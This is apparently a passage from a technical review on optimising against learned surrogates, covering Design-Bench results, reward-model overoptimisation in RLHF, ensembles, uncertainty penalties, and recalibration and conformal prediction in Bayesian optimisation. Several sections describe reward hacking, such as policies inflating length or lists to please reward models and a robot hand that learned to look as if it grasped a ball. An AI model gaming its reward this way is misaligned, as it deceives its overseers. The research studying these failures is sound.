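They tested the method on seven tasks from Design-Bench, a benchmark for offline design. Each method proposed 128 designs, and its score was the true value of the best one. The table shows how gradient ascent did without the conservative term, using one network or an ensemble.

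| Task | Best design in data | One network | Ensemble, lowest prediction | Ensemble, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorescent protein | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.864 |
| DNA that binds a protein | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| RNA translation | 0.593 | 0.695 | 0.696 | 0.693 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.506 | 0.499 |
| Body of an "ant" robot | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.479 | 0.445 |
| Body of a "kitty" robot | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.889 | 0.892 |
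| Controller of a hopping robot | 1.0 | 1.035 | 1.391 | 1.586 |

Plain gradient ascent did better than the best known design on five of the seven tasks, so searching a fixed network often works. On the ant robot it did much worse, and the ensembles made up only part of the shortfall. The conservative model was the only method to beat the best known design on every task. Its average score, after rescaling each task, was 0.985, compared with 0.852 for the ensemble average and 0.750 for one network. Most of this advantage came from the robot tasks. On the protein and RNA tasks it scored about the same as plain gradient ascent, and on the DNA task it scored lower, at 0.945.

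These scores can overstate performance for two reasons. Taking the best of 128 designs hides failures among the other 127. For the protein, RNA and superconductor tasks, the "true" value also comes from another trained model, which may make the same errors as the network under test. Plain gradient ascent failed on the robot tasks, where the true value comes from a simulator.

Bayesian optimisation did badly on the protein task, scoring 0.254, far below the best protein in the data. A bonus for uncertainty helps when each test corrects the surrogate, because it leads the search to designs whose results are informative. A search that never runs a test gains nothing from that bonus, so it should penalise uncertain designs.

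Another approach keeps the search near the data, or refits the model as the search moves. In 2020, Clara Fannjiang and Jennifer Listgarten proposed the second, under the name autofocusing. At each stage, it retrains the model with every old example weighted by

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{search}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)}$$

so that examples resembling the current designs count most. This directs the model's accuracy to the region that now matters, but it can't create data there. If the old inputs follow a standard Gaussian and the search has moved two standard deviations away, 1,000 weighted examples are worth only about 18 ordinary ones. In the tests by Trabucco and colleagues, adding autofocusing to an existing design method made little difference on most tasks, and lowered the superconductor score from 0.503 to 0.421.

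Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Offline Data-Driven Multi-Objective Optimization*, use uncertainty estimates to rank designs in problems with several goals. They score each design twice, once by its predictions and once by a pessimistic version of them. With a Gaussian process, the pessimistic score is the prediction made worse by $\alpha$ standard deviations. One design outranks another only if it is at least as good on every goal under both scores. They report that this works with Gaussian processes, Bayesian neural networks and quantile regression. However, they choose $\alpha$ so that the bounds hold for, say, 90% of a validation set of existing designs, which is weak evidence that the bounds will hold for the new designs the search generates.

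### Reward models

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers, and it creates the same problem on a larger scale. People compare pairs of answers, and maximum likelihood fits the scores $r$ under the assumption that

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = s\big(r(y) - r(y')\big)$$

where $s$ is the logistic function. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more probable, usually with a penalty of $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the original model. The optimum has a simple form:

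$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of an answer. Errors in the score therefore affect an answer's probability exponentially. If $\lambda = 0.5$ and the reward model overrates an answer by 2, the answer's probability relative to others is $e^4 \approx 55$ times what it should be. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the factor is about 3,000. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derive an exact formula for the resulting loss of true reward, in which the errors enter through this exponential.

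Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of increasingly strong optimisation. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model instead of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of those pairs. They optimised against the small models and tracked the gold score, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

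With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and more comparisons also helped. A larger language model didn't over-optimise more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model.

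The optimiser's curse in its simplest form can't explain the fall. If errors are Gaussian, equally large everywhere and independent of true quality, a fixed share of every increase in the score reflects real improvement, so the gold score should keep rising. Gao and colleagues conclude that there must be some other error, and mainly attribute it to answers unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Larger errors on unfamiliar answers could also produce a fall, as in the example with 1,000 candidates.

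More comparisons increase the achievable gain only slowly. Aouad and colleagues model the problem as a choice among answers with independent Gaussian quality, and prove that the best possible gain grows roughly like

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

for $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. In experiments over that range, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score for the smallest reward model. A line in $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain, but a line in $M$ itself explained only 57%. For best-of-$n$, $K$ is close to $\log n - 1$. The theory thus implies that the number of answers worth searching grows at most about as fast as the number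 of comparisons.

### Do ensembles and uncertainty penalties help?

Reward models that are about equally accurate on familiar answers can disagree on the answers that optimisation produces. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, fine-tuning five times from each of five pretraining runs. The models' accuracies on held-out comparisons differed by about one percentage point. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time, both for summaries and for replies from a helpful assistant.

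An ensemble can average out such disagreements. Summaries selected by a single reward model beat the original language model's in 85.3% of comparisons. Using five reward models raised this to 87.3% when they shared a pretraining run and to 90% when they were pretrained separately. Under reinforcement learning, over-optimisation was also least likely with the separately pretrained ensembles, though it still happened with the smallest reward models.

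An uncertainty penalty goes further and lowers the score when the models disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive one by imagining an adversary that can make the reward worse than expected but pays for each departure from the model's own distribution. The resulting score is

$$\tilde r = -\lambda \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\lambda}\big]$$

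For a Gaussian reward with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expectation is $e^{-\mu/\lambda + \sigma^2/2\lambda^2}$, which gives

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalty lowers an answer scored $3 \pm 1.5$ to 0.75 and an answer scored $2 \pm 0.2$ to 1.96, so the second now ranks higher. A very large $\lambda$ gives the plain average, and a very small one gives the lowest score in the ensemble. The penalty relies on an accurate estimate of $\sigma^2$, but with five reward models that estimate is typically off by about 71%, even if the models are a fair sample.

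Reinforcement learning can also give unreliable scores less weight. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, illustrate why this might matter with four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. A good short answer scored 8, and a long one full of bold type and buzzwords scored 20. The four scores averaged 9, so a common training method that compares each answer with its group would discourage the good answer and strongly encourage the bad one. Their method predicts an interval for each score and gives answers with wide intervals less influence. They report less over-optimisation on three preference datasets. The intervals' theoretical guarantee assumes that the answers resemble the calibration data, which becomes less plausible as training changes the language model.

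Other evidence for penalties is limited. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 93.6% fewer cases in which an agent exploited errors in its reward, but its experiments used small grid worlds. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty and finds that the model's size and starting weights matter most. It measures accuracy and calibration on fixed comparisons, so it doesn't show whether the estimates stay reliable under optimisation.

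Where researchers compared a penalty with simple averaging, the penalty added little. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the plain average was usually the best method or close to it. Subtracting the standard deviation was slightly better for summaries with smaller reward models, and taking the lowest score was worse. Similarly, ensembles in the Design-Bench tests had an average score of 0.829 with the lowest prediction and 0.852 with the mean. In both cases, most of the benefit seems to come from cancelling the errors of individual networks.

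### Errors that every model shares

To see what an ensemble can't correct, write the prediction of network $m$ as

$$\hat f_m(x) = f(x) + b(x) + e_m(x)$$

where $b$ is an error that all the networks share and $e_m$ is specific to one network. Averaging many networks removes $e_m$, and their spread shows how large it is. Neither affects $b$. If 1,000 candidates are equally good and the shared error has a standard deviation of 0.5, even an infinite ensemble overrates the winner by about 1.6, with no disagreement to warn anyone. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove the corresponding result for reward models. As an ensemble grows, training against its average converges to training against the shared error plus the true reward.

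Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors. In their assistant data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of all answers did. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for overall quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. The ensemble members all scored these changes as improvements, so a penalty for disagreement would hardly have discouraged them. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar failure on mathematics problems, where several language models judged the answers. Late in training, their combined score kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

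Agreement within an ensemble doesn't prove that the data rule out other explanations. The comparisons show that slightly longer summaries are better, but not what happens at twice the length. A wider range of plausible models would include some in which the benefit stops, and the error bar would then grow with length. But five networks with the same architecture and training data may all predict that the benefit continues. Better uncertainty estimates or new comparisons of the long summaries could correct this shared error. Gao and colleagues estimate that collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model $k$ times along the way would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score, if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stayed the same each time.

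Some errors come from the labels themselves, so every model that fits the data well will share them. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Its human judges preferred the attempts that looked successful, so a perfect model of their preferences would give those attempts a high score and a narrow error bar, and more comparisons from the same people would only narrow it further. Experiments with a gold reward model can't detect this problem, because the gold model that supplies the labels also serves as the truth.

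## Does recalibrating the uncertainty repair the loop?

Recalibrating a model's uncertainty sometimes improves a learning loop, but in some experiments it made the search worse. The usual methods compare past predictions with their outcomes, so they can only correct errors that show up in the data collected so far. But the loop needs accurate uncertainty about the candidates it might choose next.

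### Past tests are a poor sample of future ones

Error bars can pass a calibration check on held-out data and still be unreliable on the candidates that the loop selects. Stanton, Maddox and Wilson (2022), in *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets*, tested this on two test functions with 20 inputs, starting from data in one part of the search space. A Gaussian process's intervals contained the true values about as often as they should on randomly held-out data, but how often they did so varied widely on the designs that the search chose to test. Dale and colleagues found a similar problem with networks that had never been trained on fluorine, for which calibration on familiar materials generally didn't help.

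The number of tests is also small. If a model is perfectly calibrated, each outcome has a 50% chance of falling below the predicted median. Among $N$ outcomes, the observed share below the median has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25/N}$, which is 16 percentage points for ten tests. Recalibrating on ten tests would therefore often wrongly adjust a perfectly calibrated model by 10 or 20 points. Reducing the noise to 1.6 points takes 1,000 tests, more than most searches can run.

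### What a single correction factor can change

The simplest recalibration multiplies every error bar by the same factor $c$. This can't help an active learning rule that ranks candidates by their error bars alone, because their order stays the same. With the upper confidence bound, the rescaling has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by $c$.

Expected improvement combines the mean and the standard deviation in a more complicated way, so the recalibration factor can change which candidate is chosen. Suppose a nearby candidate has a mean 0.1 below the best value so far and a standard deviation of 0.1, while a remote candidate has a mean 0.3 below it and a standard deviation of 0.2.

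| Error bars | Expected improvement, nearby | Expected improvement, remote |
|---|---|---|
| Halved | 0.0004 | 0.00004 |
| As predicted | 0.0083 | 0.0059 |
| Doubled | 0.040 | 0.052 |

Doubling both error bars makes the search test the remote candidate instead of the nearby one. When the scaling factor $c$ is very large, expected improvement is approximately $0.4c\sigma + (\mu - y^*)/2$, so the search picks the candidate with the widest error bar almost regardless of the mean. When $c$ is very small, the search picks the candidate with the highest mean if that mean is above the best value so far. If every mean is below that value, as in this example, it picks the candidate whose shortfall is smallest relative to its error bar.

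More flexible methods correct each probability level separately. If only 70% of outcomes fell below the model's 90% limits, these methods raise the limits until 90% of outcomes would have fallen below them. But with Gaussian predictions, each corrected limit is still the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and that multiple is the same for every input. The width of any interval therefore remains proportional to the original standard deviation. If the model ranks two regions' uncertainty in the wrong order because it is too confident about one and too cautious about the other, this kind of recalibration doesn't correct the ranking.

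### Online recalibration in Bayesian optimisation

The main evidence in favour of recalibration comes from Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov (2024), in *Online Calibrated and Conformal Prediction Improves Bayesian Optimization*. Their method adds a correction to each round of an ordinary search:

1. Leave out one past test, refit the Gaussian process to the others and predict the missing outcome. Repeat this for every test.
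2. Compare the predicted probabilities with how often the outcomes occurred, and fit a correction to each probability level.
3. Apply the correction to the predictions for new candidates, and use the acquisition function to choose the next test.

The correction comes from online learning, which adjusts a prediction rule after each new outcome. To get a limit that a share $p$ of outcomes fall below, the algorithm uses the model's own limit at some level $q_t$ and updates that level:

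$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(p - o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell below the limit and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is the step size. If too many outcomes land above the limit, $q$ rises. Deshpande and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds, the share of outcomes below the limit differs from $p$ by at most

$$\frac{1+\eta}{\eta T}$$

This holds for any sequence of data, even one that an adversary chose to fool the algorithm, because $q$ can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. When $q$ rises above 1, the limit is infinite, so every outcome falls below it and $q$ comes back down. The errors on either side must therefore nearly cancel over time.

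The guarantee doesn't apply to any single prediction. Suppose $p = 0.8$, $\eta = 10$ and $q$ starts at 0, where a Gaussian's limit is minus infinity. The first outcome lies above the limit, so $q$ jumps to 8, and over the next four rounds it falls to 6, 4, 2 and 0. The limit is infinite in all four of those rounds, then the cycle repeats. Exactly 80% of outcomes fall below the limit, whatever the model predicts, but the limits are useless. The guarantee also covers only the sequence of predictions used to fit the correction. In the practical version, these are predictions of left-out past tests, so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly to the next candidate.

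In one illustration, the search began with three tests of the one-input Forrester function, none of them near the minimum. The ordinary Gaussian process was overconfident, and the search stayed at a poor local minimum. Recalibration widened the error bars, and the search soon found the right region.

The table shows the average lowest value found on three functions. Output warping transforms the outcomes before fitting the Gaussian process.

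| Function | Inputs | Gaussian process | Recalibrated | Ensemble of five Gaussian processes | Output warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester | 1 | −0.99 | −4.98 | −3.89 | −6.02 |
| Ackley | 2 | 12.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 10.5 |
| Alpine | 10 | 15.5 | 12.5 | 16.7 | 13.5 |

Recalibration beat the plain Gaussian process on all three benchmarks, although it wasn't always the best remedy. The evidence is thin because the researchers repeated each experiment only about five times. On Ackley, the two averages had error bars of 2.4 and 2.3, so the true gain could be much smaller than the measured one.

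On seven more functions, Deshpande and colleagues count four improvements, two ties and one loss. Judged by how quickly the search progressed overall, recalibration was clearly better on three, about equal on two and worse on two. When they tuned an image classifier, the recalibrated search reached a lower error on CIFAR-10 in about half as many steps, but recalibration didn't help on images of house numbers.

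### A study that found no general benefit

In *On the Role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization* (2023), Foldager, Jordahn and colleagues tested the link between calibration and regret on a larger scale. They compared Gaussian processes, deep ensembles, random forests and two mean-field Bayesian networks, each with expected improvement, the upper confidence bound and Thompson sampling. They ran the searches on 128 synthetic functions with up to ten inputs, repeating each 20 times, and on six machine learning tuning tasks, repeating each 100 times. Each search had ten random tests followed by 90 chosen ones.

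Calibration error here is the average squared gap between predicted and observed frequencies on 5,000 random inputs. Across all the results, higher calibration error went with higher regret summed over all rounds, with a correlation of 0.28 on the synthetic functions and 0.42 on the tuning tasks. Controlling for the type of surrogate removed this positive link, and the correlations became −0.06 and −0.24.

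The original correlations came from differences between types of model. The mean-field networks were badly calibrated and bad at optimisation, often worse than random search. But poor calibration may not have caused them to fail, since a model that fits the data badly will usually have both poor predictions and poor error bars. On the tuning tasks, deep ensembles had the lowest regret even though their calibration error was more than twice that of the Gaussian processes.

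Calibration may still matter despite this result. If it varies little among searches that use the same type of surrogate, a correlation within that type can easily miss a real effect. Random inputs may also be a poor test of calibration, because a search depends on the error bars of a few promising candidates. Foldager and colleagues suggest that Bayesian optimisation needs a different measure of calibration.

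Their experiments with recalibration are more direct evidence. They applied an earlier leave-one-out method by Deshpande and Kuleshov to the tuning tasks:

| Surrogate | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Total regret before | Total regret after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.014 | 0.015 | 1.60 | 1.84 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.042 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| Random forest | 0.014 | 0.011 | 1.17 | 1.19 |
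| Small mean-field network | 0.103 | 0.094 | 3.49 | 4.95 |
| Larger mean-field network | 0.109 | 0.107 | 2.98 | 3.02 |

Total regret rose for every surrogate after recalibration, though for the random forest and the larger network the change was within the noise. For the Gaussian process and the ensemble, recalibration didn't improve calibration on the random inputs. The small mean-field network became better calibrated but did much worse in the search.

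Foldager and colleagues blame the small samples. They prove that even a perfect model has an expected calibration error proportional to $1/N$ when checked on $N$ outcomes. For evenly spaced probability levels, this is about $1/(6N)$, or 0.017 with ten tests, which is more than the Gaussian process's actual error. With 100 tests it is 0.0017, so late in the search the bigger problem is probably that the tests are in unrepresentative locations.

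In another experiment, they multiplied all the error bars by a constant between 0.0001 and 100 and used expected improvement. Every surrogate was best calibrated with a factor above 1, so all were somewhat overconfident. But for most surrogates, regret rose quickly when the factor exceeded 1, while factors below 1 did little harm and sometimes helped. In the study's preprint, which used a narrower range of tasks, regret rose rapidly once the calibration error passed about 0.08.

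This result seems to contradict the argument that overconfidence is the more dangerous error, but the experiment shrank every error bar by the same factor, so the candidates kept the same order of uncertainty. It doesn't test what happens when a model is overconfident only about the region that contains the best design. The searches also began with ten random tests, which reduces the chance of missing a whole region.

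### Calibration in active learning

A single correction factor can't change how inputs rank by uncertainty, but calibration errors that differ between inputs can. Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu (2025) show this with a digit classifier in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*. They multiplied each image's logits by a different random factor, then labelled the images with the lowest confidence. This classifier was less accurate than one trained with their method, because many of the selected images were uninformative.

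The method estimates how miscalibrated the classifier is on each unlabelled image and selects the images with the highest estimated calibration error for labelling first. To make each estimate, it compares predicted probabilities with true labels on labelled images that received similar predictions. If the classifier gave "chicken" a 90% probability on many labelled images but only 60% of them showed chickens, a new image with the same prediction gets a high estimated error. When images have equal estimates, the method chooses the one with the lowest confidence.

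Bui and colleagues prove a bound on the calibration error after training. Suppose the estimates are unbiased, and the average error on the newly labelled images is at most $\epsilon$. Then the average error on the rest of the pool is also at most $\epsilon$, and with probability $1 - \delta$ the error on new data is at most

$$\epsilon + \sqrt{\frac{L^2\log(2/\delta)}{2(m+n)}}$$

where $L$ is the largest possible error, $m$ the number of unlabelled images and $n$ the number of labelled ones. With 50,000 images in total, $L = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term is only 0.006, so nearly everything depends on the assumptions. A network can memorise the labels of the selected images, which makes $\epsilon$ small without necessarily improving its predictions for the others.

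The estimate also uses only the predicted probabilities. If the classifier gives a 99.9% probability of "dog" to a picture of a chicken in an unusual setting, the method compares that picture with labelled pictures that got the same prediction. Most of those show dogs, so the estimated error is low and the chicken picture stays in the pool. The method can correct a range of probabilities that is generally too high, but it can't identify the confident mistakes within that range.

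In experiments on six image datasets, including ImageNet, Bui and colleagues report better accuracy and calibration than random choice, margin sampling, BALD and several other rules. Part of the benefit may come from labelling a more varied set of images rather than from better uncertainty estimates, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

In active learning, temperature scaling uses labelled examples that could have gone into training. *CALICO* (Querol, Nagahara and Hayashi, 2024) avoids this by training a classifier that also models which images are common in the unlabelled pool. The method was compared with an ordinary classifier on five sets of medical images, with the least confident predictions determining which images were labelled in both cases. CALICO's best accuracy was up to 1.5 percentage points higher, with a tie on one set. Calibration improved clearly on three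 sets and was about the same on two. Training on the unlabelled images could have improved accuracy directly, so these results don't show that better calibration led to better choices of images to label.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the output of any model into intervals with guaranteed coverage, the share of true outcomes that lie inside them. A simple version holds out 99 labelled examples and records how far the model's prediction missed each outcome. The 90th smallest miss becomes the half-width of every 90% interval. If a new example comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its miss is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 misses. The true outcome therefore falls within the interval at least 90% of the time, however bad the model is.

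The argument requires the examples to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. It also requires enough held-out examples. With only ten, an interval as wide as the largest miss covers a new outcome with probability 10/11, or about 91%, so no finite interval from this method can guarantee 95%.

Like expected calibration error, coverage is an average over inputs, so it can be high even if the intervals fail on every unfamiliar input. The simple version of conformal prediction also gives every interval the same width, so the widths can't be used to rank inputs by uncertainty. Dividing each prediction error by the model's error bar makes the widths vary, but this only multiplies all the error bars by the same factor, so their order doesn't change.

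### Intervals for data that the model chose

Designs chosen by a model aren't exchangeable with its training data, because the training data determine which designs the search proposes. This happens, for example, when a protein engineer trains a model on measured proteins and then uses it to propose new ones. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls this feedback covariate shift. The relation between a design and its outcome stays the same.

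Their solution weights each example by the same ratio as autofocusing, which is the example's probability under the search divided by its probability under the original sampling. Prediction errors on proteins like the proposed ones then count more. Because the proposals depend on the data, computing each example's exact weight requires working out what the search would have proposed with that example left out and the new design included. The method repeats this for every possible outcome of the new design. The resulting intervals have guaranteed coverage for any model and any number of examples, provided that both probabilities are known.

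Keeping the guarantee can require intervals too wide to use. Suppose 99 training examples each have a weight of 1 and the new design has a weight of 12. The new design then has 12/111, or 11%, of the total weight, which exceeds the 10% of outcomes that a 90% interval may miss, so the interval must include every possible value. Conformal prediction can't replace missing data, but an engineer who sees an infinite interval at least knows not to rely on the prediction. Fannjiang and colleagues recommend using the intervals to choose search settings that balance a high predicted value against uncertainty.

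Stanton and colleagues extended this approach to Bayesian optimisation. They trained a classifier to distinguish past tests from likely new queries, and estimated the weights from its output. The acquisition function then used the conformal intervals, which steered the search towards regions where the data could support the required coverage. They allowed a miss rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ tests, or 12.5% after 64.

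On the functions with 20 inputs, coverage on the chosen designs closely matched its target, and the search found designs about as good as those from standard methods. On two problems where the model wrongly assumed constant noise, the conformal search found better designs with fewer tests than two methods built for varying noise. Some of the improvement in coverage probably came from choosing designs closer to the data, where prediction is easier. Stanton and colleagues also acknowledge that the coverage guarantee doesn't strictly apply, because the search had chosen its own earlier data.

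Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, closed much of this theoretical gap by proving that conformal prediction can work for any data distribution if the weights account for how probable each ordering of the data is. The general version is impractical because even ten examples have 3.6 million orderings, but they derived faster versions for cases where a model chooses the data over several rounds.

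*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) distinguishes this work, which adjusts the intervals in advance for the expected shift, from online methods, which correct them after errors occur. *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Localized Online Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses an online method whose correction to a Gaussian process can vary by region. This could change how candidates rank by uncertainty, which multiplying every uncertainty by the same factor can't do, but correcting a region still requires tests in or near it.

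### When recalibration has helped

Recalibration has helped most when the search started with very few tests and a poorly fitting surrogate. In *Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation Improves Bayesian Optimization*, Deshpande and Kuleshov (2023) varied the starting conditions on the Forrester function. The scores below measure how slowly the search progressed, so lower is better.

| Setting | Original | Recalibrated | Runs in which recalibration did better |
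|---|---|---|---|
| 3 starting tests | 0.345 | 0.281 | 80% |
| 4 starting tests | 0.061 | 0.056 | 80% |
| 7 starting tests | 0.074 | 0.072 | 40% |
| 10 starting tests | 0.082 | 0.083 | 40% |
| Surrogate limited to straight lines | 1.000 | 0.522 | 100% |

The benefit had disappeared when the search began with ten tests, the number that Foldager and colleagues used. This may explain much of the disagreement between the two groups. The benefit was largest when the surrogate could represent only straight lines but the function was curved. Even a few past tests can reveal the errors of such a surrogate, and wider error bars then push the search out of the region where it is stuck.

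When an active learning rule ranks candidates by uncertainty alone, recalibration can help only if the correction varies between inputs. Fitting such a correction requires labelled data from the regions where the model is wrong.

Conformal methods have mainly improved the prediction intervals for chosen designs and have had little effect on how quickly the search finds good ones. The better intervals can still help someone decide whether a proposed protein is worth making, as long as the existing data include enough similar proteins.
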